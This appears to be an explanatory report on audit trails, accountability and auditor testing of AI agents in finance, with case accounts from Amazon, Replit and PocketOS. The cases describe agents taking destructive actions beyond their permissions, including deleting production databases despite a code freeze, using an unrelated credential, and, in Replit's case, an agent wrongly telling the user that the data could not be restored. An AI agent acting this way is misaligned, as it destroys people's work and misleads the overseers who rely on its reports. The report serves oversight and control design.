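| Still unknown | What the company has established | Why the gap matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The head of accounts payable approved the change, and the company has accepted the loss. Five agents share the account that made it. | The company has to stop all five or risk leaving the faulty one running |
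| Who authorized it | Run 7f3a of the supplier-records agent made the change, and the company has accepted the loss. Nobody kept Okafor's request. | Okafor may have been dishonest or vague, or the agent may have gone beyond a clear request |
| Who bears the consequences | Run 7f3a made the change, and the head of accounts payable approved it. The company, its bank and the agent's supplier each want another to pay. | A log can't settle what the contracts leave open |

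The last problem already affects shoppers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant in a purchase received, which can help in a dispute. But as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out, the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. Good records may prove that nobody authorized a purchase, but they don't determine who has to pay for it.

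### What the record should contain

An audit trail is a record from which someone else can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. For an agent's change to supplier 4471, it would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Supplier-records agent, run 7f3a | Which copy to examine, and which to stop |
| Model and configuration version | The model version the provider reports, instructions version 12, tool list version 5 | Whether the behavior began with an update |
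| Instructing person | m.okafor: "Correct the postal addresses of the suppliers on this list" | Whether anyone asked for this change |
| Permission used | Update supplier records, for five minutes | Whether the agent should have been able to make it |
| Inputs | The email and the supplier's record, as the agent read them | What may have led the agent to make it |
| Action | At 14:02, account ending 2207 replaced with account ending 9135 | What to reverse |
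| Approval | None, because the rules in force required none | Who had a chance to stop it |
| Result | The supplier system accepted the change | Whether the action took effect, and which payments to check |

The instructing person's exact words matter as much as the name, because they show that Okafor asked only for postal addresses.

An engineer can usually reproduce a script's mistake by rerunning the script on the same invoice, but an agent may not repeat its mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies explain that identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, other material in its working memory, or changes in the systems it reads. The company therefore has to save what the agent read at the time, including emails that someone might later delete.

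The agencies also warn that such logs become large and repetitive. Finding the relevant entries is probably harder than storing them. If each of 2,000 daily actions leaves 200 kilobytes of material, a year's records take up about 146 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Searching them is especially hard when several agents and business systems each keep their own logs. It helps if every system records the same run number and each sub-agent's entries also include its parent's run number.

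The agent shouldn't be the only source for these entries. The login server can record the identity and permission, the approval system can record the decision, and the supplier system can record the change. The six agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs through several independent monitors. If the agent reports correcting an address but the supplier system shows a new bank account, the company has found a problem without trusting the agent.

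The record should also include refused requests, since ten failed attempts to change a bank account may be the first sign of an attack. It should omit passwords and access tokens. Fisher and Galluzzo note in their NIST post that companies often leave credentials unprotected in logs.

### Protecting the record from alteration

The audit trail needs protection from administrators as well as agents. The company should store it where the agents have no write access, in a system that allows new entries but not changes to old ones, and put it under an administrator who doesn't run the agents.

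A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different one. The system calculates the fingerprint of each record from that record and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Suppose the day's trail has 2,000 records, and someone edits record 500 to make it look as if Okafor asked for a new bank account. The fingerprint of record 500 no longer matches its text. Correcting that fingerprint would break the link to record 501, so they would have to recompute every later fingerprint to the end of the day.

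A computer could recalculate all 1,501 fingerprints almost instantly, so the chain alone doesn't stop an administrator who controls the whole file. The company also has to send the day's last fingerprint to someone the administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. Any later edit would then produce a final fingerprint that differs from the auditor's copy.

Even this can't show that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything. The company can look for omissions by comparing counts. If the supplier system shows ten new bank accounts this week and the audit trail contains nine, somebody should investigate the missing record.

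A company also has to keep the record long enough for it to be there when fraud is discovered. Billing schemes in the ACFE's study went undetected for a median of 14 months, so a company that deletes logs after 90 days would have lost the earliest records of most of them by the time they were detected.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent chose to delete the system's environment and rebuild it, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The article summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report that cited four people familiar with the matter.

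Amazon replied that the event was brief and extremely limited. The company said it affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the event. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

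The two accounts of the agent's access are compatible. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. Amazon points out that Kiro asks its user for authorization by default, while the Financial Times reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

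Amazon has a reasonable case for user error. People had set the wrong permissions before the agent did anything, and a careless engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand. The case for AI error is that the agent reportedly chose to delete a live system as a way to fix it, which an engineer with the same permissions wouldn't usually do. Both explanations can be true, since either narrower permissions or a better decision by the agent would have prevented the outage.

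A complete audit trail would narrow the dispute by showing whether Kiro's request for authorization was switched on and whether the engineer saw the word "delete" before approving. Amazon's statement doesn't address either point. Blaming the "user" is also vague, since the word could mean the engineer, the person who configured the role or the manager who let engineers change production without a second approval.

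AWS employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder reports that Amazon said the incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the incident affected only internal systems.

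A similar argument followed in March. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an internal Amazon document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, that reference was deleted before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI hadn't caused it. The deletion may have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding. To tell which, an investigator would need the document's earlier versions and the reason for the change, so incident reports should have the same protection as logs.

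### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create programs by describing them. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent was working in the development environment but could also change the production database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, barring changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The platform did not enforce these instructions and carried out the deletion.

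The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the old data wouldn't work. Lemkin tried it and got the data back. The Stack reported that Replit's documentation described a way to undo database changes.

Unlike Amazon, Replit didn't blame the user. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Gizmodo quotes him promising Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit also began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode that lets the agent discuss plans but not carry them out.

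Lemkin let an experimental tool work near live data, which someone could call user error, but a customer can't easily correct a platform that gives a development agent access to production. In this case, the company that could fix the problem also accepted the blame.

### PocketOS and its suppliers

The best-documented case of 2026 happened on Friday, April 24, at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations and payments. Both PocketOS and Railway, which hosted its database, published detailed accounts. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in a test environment. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume. The volume held the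 production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane didn't know that it could also delete production data. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project but admits that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that this token gave access to everything in the account.

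**Approval.** The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such period when a program sent the same request directly.

On Saturday, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By April 27, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

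Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers. Railway accepted that its interface and token setup needed work, but wrote that the agent had wrongly decided deletion was a reasonable step. Tom's Hardware found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS also bears some responsibility because it left a powerful token in a file and relied on backups stored with the original data, though it is hard for a company to guard against permissions it doesn't know a token has.

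Some users blame themselves. Nolan's March article describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose Claude Code agent deleted a website's live systems after a setup mistake on a new laptop. AWS helped restore the data. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

More recent cases are less well documented. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* describes a loss of "hundreds of days" of production work, which forced the broadcaster to postpone the premiere. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Preda, 2026) covers four incidents that OpenAI reported in October, including an unauthorized cryptocurrency payment and an agent's download of 147,451 rows from non-public tables. AI evaluators missed some of the agents' violations, so a company shouldn't rely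 on another model alone to read its audit trail.

Amazon, Replit and Railway assigned blame differently, but all three responded with controls outside the model. Amazon added a second reviewer, Replit separated its databases, and Railway added a delay before deletion. A company can make such changes without first settling whether the user or the AI made the error.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

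When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane treated this as a written confession. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when it saw what looked like an empty database.

These answers resemble testimony, but a language model produces them as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation with words that fit. When an angry user asks why it broke the rules, an apology that lists the rules fits well, whether or not it describes what led to the deletion. The model might have given another reason if the user had phrased the question differently.

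The model also can't inspect most of what happened inside it when it chose the action. It has the text of the conversation and perhaps some notes it wrote along the way. If a company asks a new copy of the agent about last week's change, that copy has only the records it receives and interprets them much as an outsider would. A person can misremember or invent a motive too, but can usually add facts that aren't in the records.

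Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, a claim much easier to check than one about its motives. If Lemkin had believed it, the loss might have become permanent.

An agent's explanation can still help an investigation, provided someone checks it. The PocketOS agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, which a log of the pages it opened could confirm. It also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment. No log could confirm that directly, but a note of the assumption written before the deletion would support it. Notes written before an action are generally better evidence than later explanations because nobody has yet asked the agent to justify itself, though they may still omit what influenced the choice.

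The investigator should therefore start with the inputs, permissions and actions, and test the agent's explanation against them. For supplier 4471, the company could give copies of the agent the same email with and without the fraudster's request. If most copies change the bank account only when the email includes the request, that is much stronger evidence of the cause than the agent's explanation.

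### People who can answer for an agent

An agent has nothing to lose and can't sign a certification that carries legal penalties, so its duties have to fall on people and companies. The six agencies recommend that organizations define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. These policies work best if each person answers for something they control.

| Person or company | What they can fairly answer for |
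|---|---|
| The person who gives the instruction | Whether the request was honest and reasonably clear |
| The approver | Whether they checked the evidence before agreeing |
| The accountable owner | What the agent is for, what it may do, and whether it should keep running |
| The administrator | Whether the permissions and settings match what the owner approved |
| The senior manager | Whether the owner has enough authority, time and skill |
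| The chief executive and chief financial officer | The company's controls and financial reports |
| The suppliers | What they promised, such as working permission limits and notice of changes |

US securities law places much of the responsibility for a public company's financial reports on its chief executive and chief financial officer. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires both to certify the company's periodic reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement, and that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. Under section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is willful.

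An officer who honestly doesn't know that an agent has entered false invoices hasn't committed this crime. But blaming the agent doesn't show that the officer set up and evaluated adequate controls. If nobody can establish which agents are able to change the accounts, the officer has little basis for the certification.

The law fits agents less well where it depends on a person's state of mind. The Securities Exchange Act prohibits anyone from knowingly circumventing a company's internal accounting controls. A manager who tells an agent to split a payment into smaller ones to avoid an approval limit could violate this rule. If the agent splits the payment without being told to, there may be no person who knew. The company can still be liable, because it can breach its duties to keep accurate books and maintain adequate controls without intending to.

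The officers' certification has a similar gap. The officers must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud involving managers or other employees with a significant role in internal controls, but an agent isn't an employee, even if it does the work of one. They must separately report serious weaknesses in the controls, which should cover an agent that can be tricked into paying a fraudster. Reporting the incident itself would also be sensible.

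Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022, a listed company that corrects its accounts because of a material error must generally recover the excess bonuses its executives received based on the wrong figures, even if nobody misbehaved. An agent's mistake could therefore cost executives money, which gives them a reason to care about the controls. Most errors by agents, however, will be too small to require a correction of the accounts.

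**The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime**, which covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms, goes further in connecting particular managers to particular activities. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for the activity involved, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

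Senior managers remain responsible for work they delegate. The regime's conduct rules require them to delegate to an appropriate person and to oversee how that person does the work. An agent isn't a person in this sense, so a bank would be safer treating it as a tool that remains the responsibility of the manager and any employee the manager puts in charge of it.

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK financial regulator, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. Abarca had been chief information officer of the bank TSB when its 2018 move to a new computer system left many customers unable to use their accounts properly. The regulator found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised its outsourcing adequately, including getting enough assurance that the main supplier was ready. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its AI agent is safe would be in a similar position.

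The regime has also required that anyone who approves a trading algorithm, or a significant change to one, be certified by their firm as fit and proper. A company outside finance could likewise name the people who may approve a new agent or model version, and check each year that they are competent to do so.

The British approach seems better suited to agents because it holds responsible the managers who decide how to use them, while US certifications are the responsibility of two officers who may never have heard of the supplier-records agent. But an agent might still lose a supplier's money even if every manager took reasonable steps, and the British test would then hold none of them responsible. In that case, the firm should bear the loss without blaming an employee.

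Suppliers can share the cost if the contract requires it, but they can't take over the officers' certification or a British senior manager's duties. The contract should therefore cover evidence as well as money. A company might require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, keep logs for an agreed period and help with investigations. PocketOS depended on a coding tool, a model developer and a hosting company, so a contract with only one of them could still have left each free to blame the others.

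### An owner who can't stop the agent

Naming an accountable owner is easy, and a company may be tempted to do nothing more. Suppose the head of accounts payable is registered as the owner of 40 agents, but the IT department chooses their models, a consultant wrote their instructions, and only an administrator can switch them off. If an agent pays a fraudster, the company can name the owner in its report but still knows little about who could have prevented the payment.

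This is unfair to the owner and makes the next failure more likely. The people who control the model and the permissions have less reason to improve them if someone else takes the blame. Employees may avoid becoming owners, or hide small incidents. The owner may approve every access review without reading it, since a refusal wouldn't change anything.

Amazon's engineers may have been in a similar position. Engadget reports that the company's leaders had set a target for 80% of developers to use Kiro every week, and were tracking who did. The target doesn't excuse a careless change to a live system, but "user error" is an incomplete explanation if managers encouraged engineers to use the agent, gave them more access than expected and didn't require a second person's approval.

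There is a case for naming an owner even before that person has full control. Without a name, each team can assume that another is watching the agent, and a named owner at least has a reason to ask for more authority. But this works only if the owner can refuse. The company could let an agent start only after its owner has accepted the role in writing, and the owner should be able to:

- stop the agent at any hour without asking permission
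- reject a new permission, instruction or model version before it takes effect
- read the audit trail without going through the team that runs the agent
- spend enough time on the job, and get technical help when needed

If the last condition takes half an hour per agent each month, a person who owns 40 agents would spend 20 hours a month on it, so this condition alone may limit how many agents one person can own.

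The owner doesn't have to make every decision. An administrator can manage permissions and a technical team can choose models, and each should answer for that work. But the agent should still have a single owner who can stop it entirely, because several equal owners could each wait for another to act.

The six agencies recommend regularly comparing the register of agents with those actually running, which would reveal agents that nobody registered. The company could use the same check to find agents whose owners have left or changed jobs. It could pass each of these agents to the owner's manager for a week and suspend it automatically if nobody has accepted it by then.

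A company can test whether an agent's registered owner can control it by asking the owner, without warning, to stop the agent during a quiet hour. If the owner has to find an administrator to do this, the register lists the wrong person or the owner lacks a power the job requires.

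## Whether auditors accept what agents do

An accountable owner can vouch for an agent inside the company, but an outside auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's word. At a large US public company, the auditor gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting as a whole, not on each agent, and has to decide whether an agent's work supports that opinion.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets the rules for this audit in *AS 2201*. Many smaller companies don't need such an audit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed raising the threshold for requiring one to $2 billion in publicly held shares. The Center for Audit Quality's council of audit committee members considers the proposal too broad, according to the center's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026). Where no auditor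 tests the controls, investors have only management's assessment of them.

### Doing the work or checking it

An agent that enters invoices is processing transactions. An agent that compares invoices with orders and blocks the ones that don't match is performing a control. So is an agent that reviews each quarter who can change supplier bank details and flags people who have moved to another job. (Auditors' own use of AI is a separate subject.)

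Two of COSO's examples show why it matters whether an AI performs a process or acts as a control. In one, an AI process recorded expected expenses from past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. Staff caught the error through a separate control, the month-end comparison of figures. In the other, the AI was the control. It searched the supplier file for duplicates and missed some after new suppliers were added in a local currency format. COSO mentions no second check that would have found them.

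If an agent is itself a control, the auditor has to test the agent's own performance. If it only processes transactions, the auditor may be able to test and rely on the controls around it instead.

An agent that reviews access deserves particular attention because other controls depend on its work. The reliability of business systems depends on IT general controls, which cover access, changes and operations and include access reviews. If the agent fails to notice that a developer can secretly change the 2% limit in the invoice-matching script, the auditor has less reason to trust the script, even though no agent has run or changed it.

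### How an auditor tests a control

AS 2201 requires auditors to test both a control's design and its operation. For example, a company may require a clerk to phone a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details. The design is sound if the call would prevent or detect a material error or fraud when made by someone with the necessary authority and competence. If the rule lets the clerk use a phone number from the email that requested the change, the design fails even if the clerk always follows the rule.

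To test the control's operation, the auditor checks whether the clerk made the calls as prescribed and had the authority and competence to do so. The standard ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table shows how each applies to matching an invoice with an order.

| Test, weakest first | With a clerk | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask how the clerk matches invoices | Ask the agent's owner and administrator |
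| Observation | Watch the clerk match one | Watch one live run |
| Inspection | Read the clerk's notes and the documents | Read the log, the original documents and the version records |
| Re-performance | Match the invoice again independently | Match the invoice again without using the agent |

Auditors can never rely on inquiry alone, even with a person, so an agent's account of its own reasoning isn't enough either. Rerunning the agent is a poor substitute for re-performance, because a second run may repeat the same mistake or give a different answer without showing which is right.

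An auditor can't conclude that a control works just because the accounts contain no errors. The standard requires a direct test of the control, since the accounts may be correct through luck or because another control caught the problem. A company therefore can't defend an agent just by pointing to a year without errors in the accounts.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Electronic information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, including IT general controls where they apply. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a log that the agent, or the team running it, could have edited.

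A newer paragraph in AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company receives from outsiders and gives to its auditor. The PCAOB requires auditors to understand where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, then to test either the information or the relevant controls. For example, if an agent has turned a supplier's emailed invoice into a tidy record, the auditor may need the original to see whether the agent changed the amount. The paragraph applies to fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025, so it covers calendar-year 2026 audits.

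### Why a script needs one test and a clerk needs many

An auditor can test the invoice-matching script on one invoice just inside its 2% limit and another just outside it. If the script handles both correctly, testing fifty more adds little, because the script will apply the same rule to each.

In later years, the auditor may not have to repeat the test. AS 2201 allows benchmarking, in which the auditor tests an automated control once and then verifies that it hasn't changed. The general controls over program changes, access and operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. The auditor also has to consider any tables and settings the control uses, because raising the limit from 2% to 20% would defeat the script without changing its code. After a while, the auditor needs to test the script again to set a new baseline.

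A clerk who matches one invoice correctly may make a mistake on the next through haste or fatigue, so the auditor tests a sample of the clerk's work.

An agent can treat two similar invoices differently, so a correct answer on one is little evidence that it will handle another with different wording correctly. Freezing the agent's model, instructions and settings helps, but one test still isn't enough, even though the agent is automated.

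Many companies can't freeze the model. AS 2201 says benchmarking is especially effective for purchased software when the vendor doesn't let customers change the code. A company that rents a model can't change it either, but the provider can. KPMG suggests asking whether an orchestrator agent can choose the model for each task. If it can, two invoices processed on the same morning might go to different models.

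Sampling an agent's work the way auditors sample a clerk's only partly solves the problem, because an update can change how the agent handles every invoice overnight, while a clerk's habits usually change gradually. Acciarri and Sullivan argue that periodic testing suits traditional controls because their behavior is stable. For agents, they recommend continuous monitoring, broader samples and defined limits on variation. Their argument follows from how auditors already treat scripts.

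### What a clean sample shows

AS 2201 leaves the amount of testing to the auditor's judgment about risk. If an agent got one payment in ten wrong, an auditor who checked 25 of its payments would still find no errors about 7% of the time.

More generally, if the agent's error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen payments are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean sample still allows at 95% confidence:

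*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The last column applies this to an agent that makes 90 payments a day, or 22,500 in a working year.

| Items checked, all correct | Highest error rate still allowed | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | About 2,540 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 1,100 |
| 299 | 1.0% | About 225 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About 22 |

These are upper limits, and the agent may have made no errors at all. The same arithmetic applies to clerks. Auditors can accept small samples because they also have evidence from other controls, and AS 2201 doesn't require a control to work perfectly every time. One error in the sample raises the limit to 17.6% for 25 items and 7.7% for 60.

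All these figures assume that the agent stayed the same throughout the period. Suppose the auditor spreads 60 items evenly over the year, and the provider replaces the model on October 1. Only 15 items then come from the new model, and 15 clean items are consistent with an error rate of up to 18.1%. The auditor's opinion on controls is about their state at year-end, so the new model matters most. If the agent changed every month, the auditor would have only five items from each version, and the upper limit on the error rate would be 45%.

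An average can also hide poor accuracy on one kind of document. COSO describes an AI tool that extracted contract clauses accurately from clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. If 5% of a company's invoices arrive by fax, a sample of 60 invoices will contain about three faxes. The auditor would learn more by sampling the faxes separately.

Ordinary samples are even less useful when the agent's job is to catch bad invoices. If 1% of invoices are bad, a sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none, in which case an agent that approved everything would pass. The company should instead give the agent invoices with known faults, in a test copy of the system. If the agent caught all 60 faulty invoices, the 4.9% limit would apply to the share it misses, at least for the kinds of faults tested.

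Agents have one advantage over clerks in that a company can test them on far more invoices than it would ask a clerk to match. An agent could probably match 2,995 old invoices in an afternoon. Establishing the right answers would take a person about 100 hours, at two minutes per invoice. The company can reuse those answers whenever the model changes, but it would have to keep adding new kinds of invoices and new tricks to the test.

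COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may have to change for AI, from pass or fail to acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage and other qualities. That seems reasonable for misread postcodes, but for payments to fraudsters a company would need to count the money at risk as well as the number of mistakes, because even a low error rate can allow a large loss.

### When the company relies on the agent's answer

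How much evidence an auditor will want depends partly on whether the company relies on the AI. Under COSO's working definition, drawn from industry discussions, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial reporting control is well designed or works.

COSO's two examples concern journal entries, the individual records in a company's accounts. In the first, which COSO counts as reliance, AI matches each entry to its supporting documents, and management reviews and approves the entries using only the AI's output. In the second, which COSO doesn't count as reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review.

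The first example is more important because it counts as reliance despite the human approval. A manager who clicks "Approve" after reading the agent's summary adds a signature but no independent evidence. By the same test, a clerk who phones supplier 4471 and types in the account number independently isn't relying on the agent's answer.

When an agent's work is relied on, COSO expects the company to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, resolve exceptions and keep enough evidence to support the control. Otherwise, the company may need to do proportionately less.

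COSO's guidance on samples seems too generous. If a manager repeats 60 of an AI's 5,000 matches, the company still depends on the AI for the other 4,940. COSO sets no minimum sample, so a company could claim not to rely on an agent that does almost all the work. An auditor would be justified in treating the 60 matches as a test of the AI, and in asking how high an error rate that test can't rule out.

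### When a weakness is serious enough to report

Suppose a company loses $40,000 because its agent changed a supplier's bank account. The sum is trivial for a large company, but the loss may still reveal a material weakness, which is a flaw in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement going undetected. A company with even one material weakness can't report that its internal control over financial reporting is effective.

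Under AS 2201, the severity of a flaw depends on the misstatement it could have caused, whether or not one occurred. If the same agent handles $200 million of payments a year, the auditor has to consider how much of that total the flaw exposed. Besides losing cash, the company may misstate its accounts by recording the supplier's bill as paid when it still owes the money.

Other controls can reduce a flaw's severity if they are precise enough to catch a material misstatement. A daily cap on payments to new bank accounts would limit the loss, and regularly comparing the company's records with suppliers' statements would reveal unpaid bills. A brief yearly review of total spending probably wouldn't do either. Several small flaws can combine into a material weakness, so if an agent's excessive access and missing logs affect the same account, the company has to assess them together.

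### Agents inside a supplier's software

A company may use an agent it didn't build or choose, because the supplier of its accounting software has added one. The company usually can't inspect the supplier's systems, so it relies on reports from independent accountants. For financial reporting, the main one is the SOC 1 report, which covers the supplier's controls that affect its customers' financial statements.

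| Document | What it can show | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 report | Whether the controls it covers worked during a stated period | Risks specific to the agent |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over matters such as security and availability | Whether the agent's accounting entries are right |
| AI certificate | Whether the provider meets a standard for managing AI | Risks in the customer's own financial processes |

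KPMG warns that standard SOC 1 reports may not address all the risks of agents. A report might have control objectives for the accounting system as a whole but none for the agent inside it. KPMG also recommends checking whether the provider depends on other companies, such as a model developer, and obtaining reports from any that are significant. AI certificates can help a customer assess a provider but generally don't address the risks that matter for financial reporting.

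A supplier may also introduce an agent after the period its SOC 1 report covers. Suppose the report covers January to September, the supplier switches on an invoice-matching agent in October, and the customer's year ends in December. The report could be clean even though nobody has tested the agent. Under AS 2201, the auditor should ask the customer's management about changes since the report and, if the risk is high enough, get more evidence, perhaps by visiting the supplier. But management may not have heard about the agent.

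SOC 1 reports often assume that customers carry out certain controls, such as reviewing exceptions. KPMG expects these human controls to become more important as suppliers add AI. A company that turns on a supplier's agent to save work may therefore have to add its own checks, and the auditor will want evidence that someone does them.

SEC staff share the concern about suppliers. At a June 2026 conference, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, asked whether management properly understands these systems and what assurance their providers give, according to Ho in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) has given the accountants who write SOC reports some guidance on how a provider's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 work, according to Bacudo (2026) in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial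 auditors*.

### What audit firms and finance executives recommend

Audit firms want companies to know where they use AI. BDO's *AI in Financial Reporting* treats a list of AI uses as the foundation for controls and audits. KPMG also recommends an inventory of agents, as do PwC's Acciarri and Sullivan. Such lists are hard to keep complete. The CAQ warns of "invisible AI" in everyday business software and of employees using unapproved tools. Dusza pointed out that only a small group of people could change traditional financial systems, while companies now encourage employees at every level to experiment with AI.

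The firms also want to extend IT general controls to agents. For BDO, this means controlling who can reach a model's logic and data, testing and approving updates before use, and handling processing errors. KPMG recommends treating agents as privileged system actors, which fits this approach because it gives the auditor permissions and actions to check. KPMG adds that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail.

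Acciarri and Sullivan propose a demanding test in which an auditor picks a transaction at random and the company has to reconstruct it from its start to the final accounting entry, across every system involved. The audit should also cover the software that coordinates the agents. A company could run the test itself before the auditor does, and the first attempt would probably show which system fails to keep a shared reference number.

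These recommendations mostly describe good preparation. None of the three firms' documents gives an acceptable error rate or a sample size for an agent, so a company could follow every recommendation and still disagree with its auditor about whether the agent is reliable enough. Some variation between companies is sensible, but without any figures to start from, each company has a lot to negotiate with its auditor.

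The framework that finance executives published in June 2026, FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, is more concerned with how to test an AI system. It notes that financial controls have traditionally left a visible trail of people reviewing and approving, but even the people responsible for an AI system may be unable to inspect the logic behind its output. The framework therefore focuses on outcomes, which a company can check.

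Besides comparing two models, the framework offers three approaches: people can review outputs at important points, the company can test the system on cases with known answers, and software can watch for unusual trends. For an invoice agent, a sudden fall in the share of invoices it sends to a person would be worth investigating, even if every payment looked normal. According to FEI, the framework also covers which AI systems fall within Sarbanes-Oxley assessments and how to resolve unusual results. The CAQ recommends it to audit committees, which suggests that auditors take it seriously but doesn't bind any auditor to accept its methods.

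The AICPA issued a practice aid for auditors in October. Bacudo reports that it advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, and to distinguish AI from standard automation because the difference may affect the risk assessment. The AICPA plans to add more detailed guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. Companies with agents probably need that guidance most.

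### What the PCAOB has said by December 2026

The PCAOB appears to have issued no standard or guidance specifically about agents that companies use in financial reporting. AS 2201 dates from 2007, and the amended version that takes effect on December 15, 2026 leaves its paragraphs on testing controls unchanged. The recent amendments to AS 1105 and a related standard deal with technology-assisted analysis in general. Svetlana Gadzhieva notes in an article for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, that the PCAOB explicitly said the amendments were not specifically about AI.

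The subject is on the PCAOB's agenda, however. In May it planned research on whether to act on the growing use of technology-based tools "by auditors and preparers" (Deloitte, *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities*, 2026). The research could cover agents used by preparers, the companies that produce the accounts. A later request for comment included a possible project on data and technology, with AI as part of "a critical emerging issue" (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time*). The PCAOB updated its agendas on October 1, after the comment period (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026), but an agenda item isn't guidance on what evidence auditors should accept this year.

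Audit firms with a difficult case can consult the PCAOB through a process it set up on June 25 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*). This could help a firm whose client lets an agent release payments. The process would help other companies more if the PCAOB published its answers.

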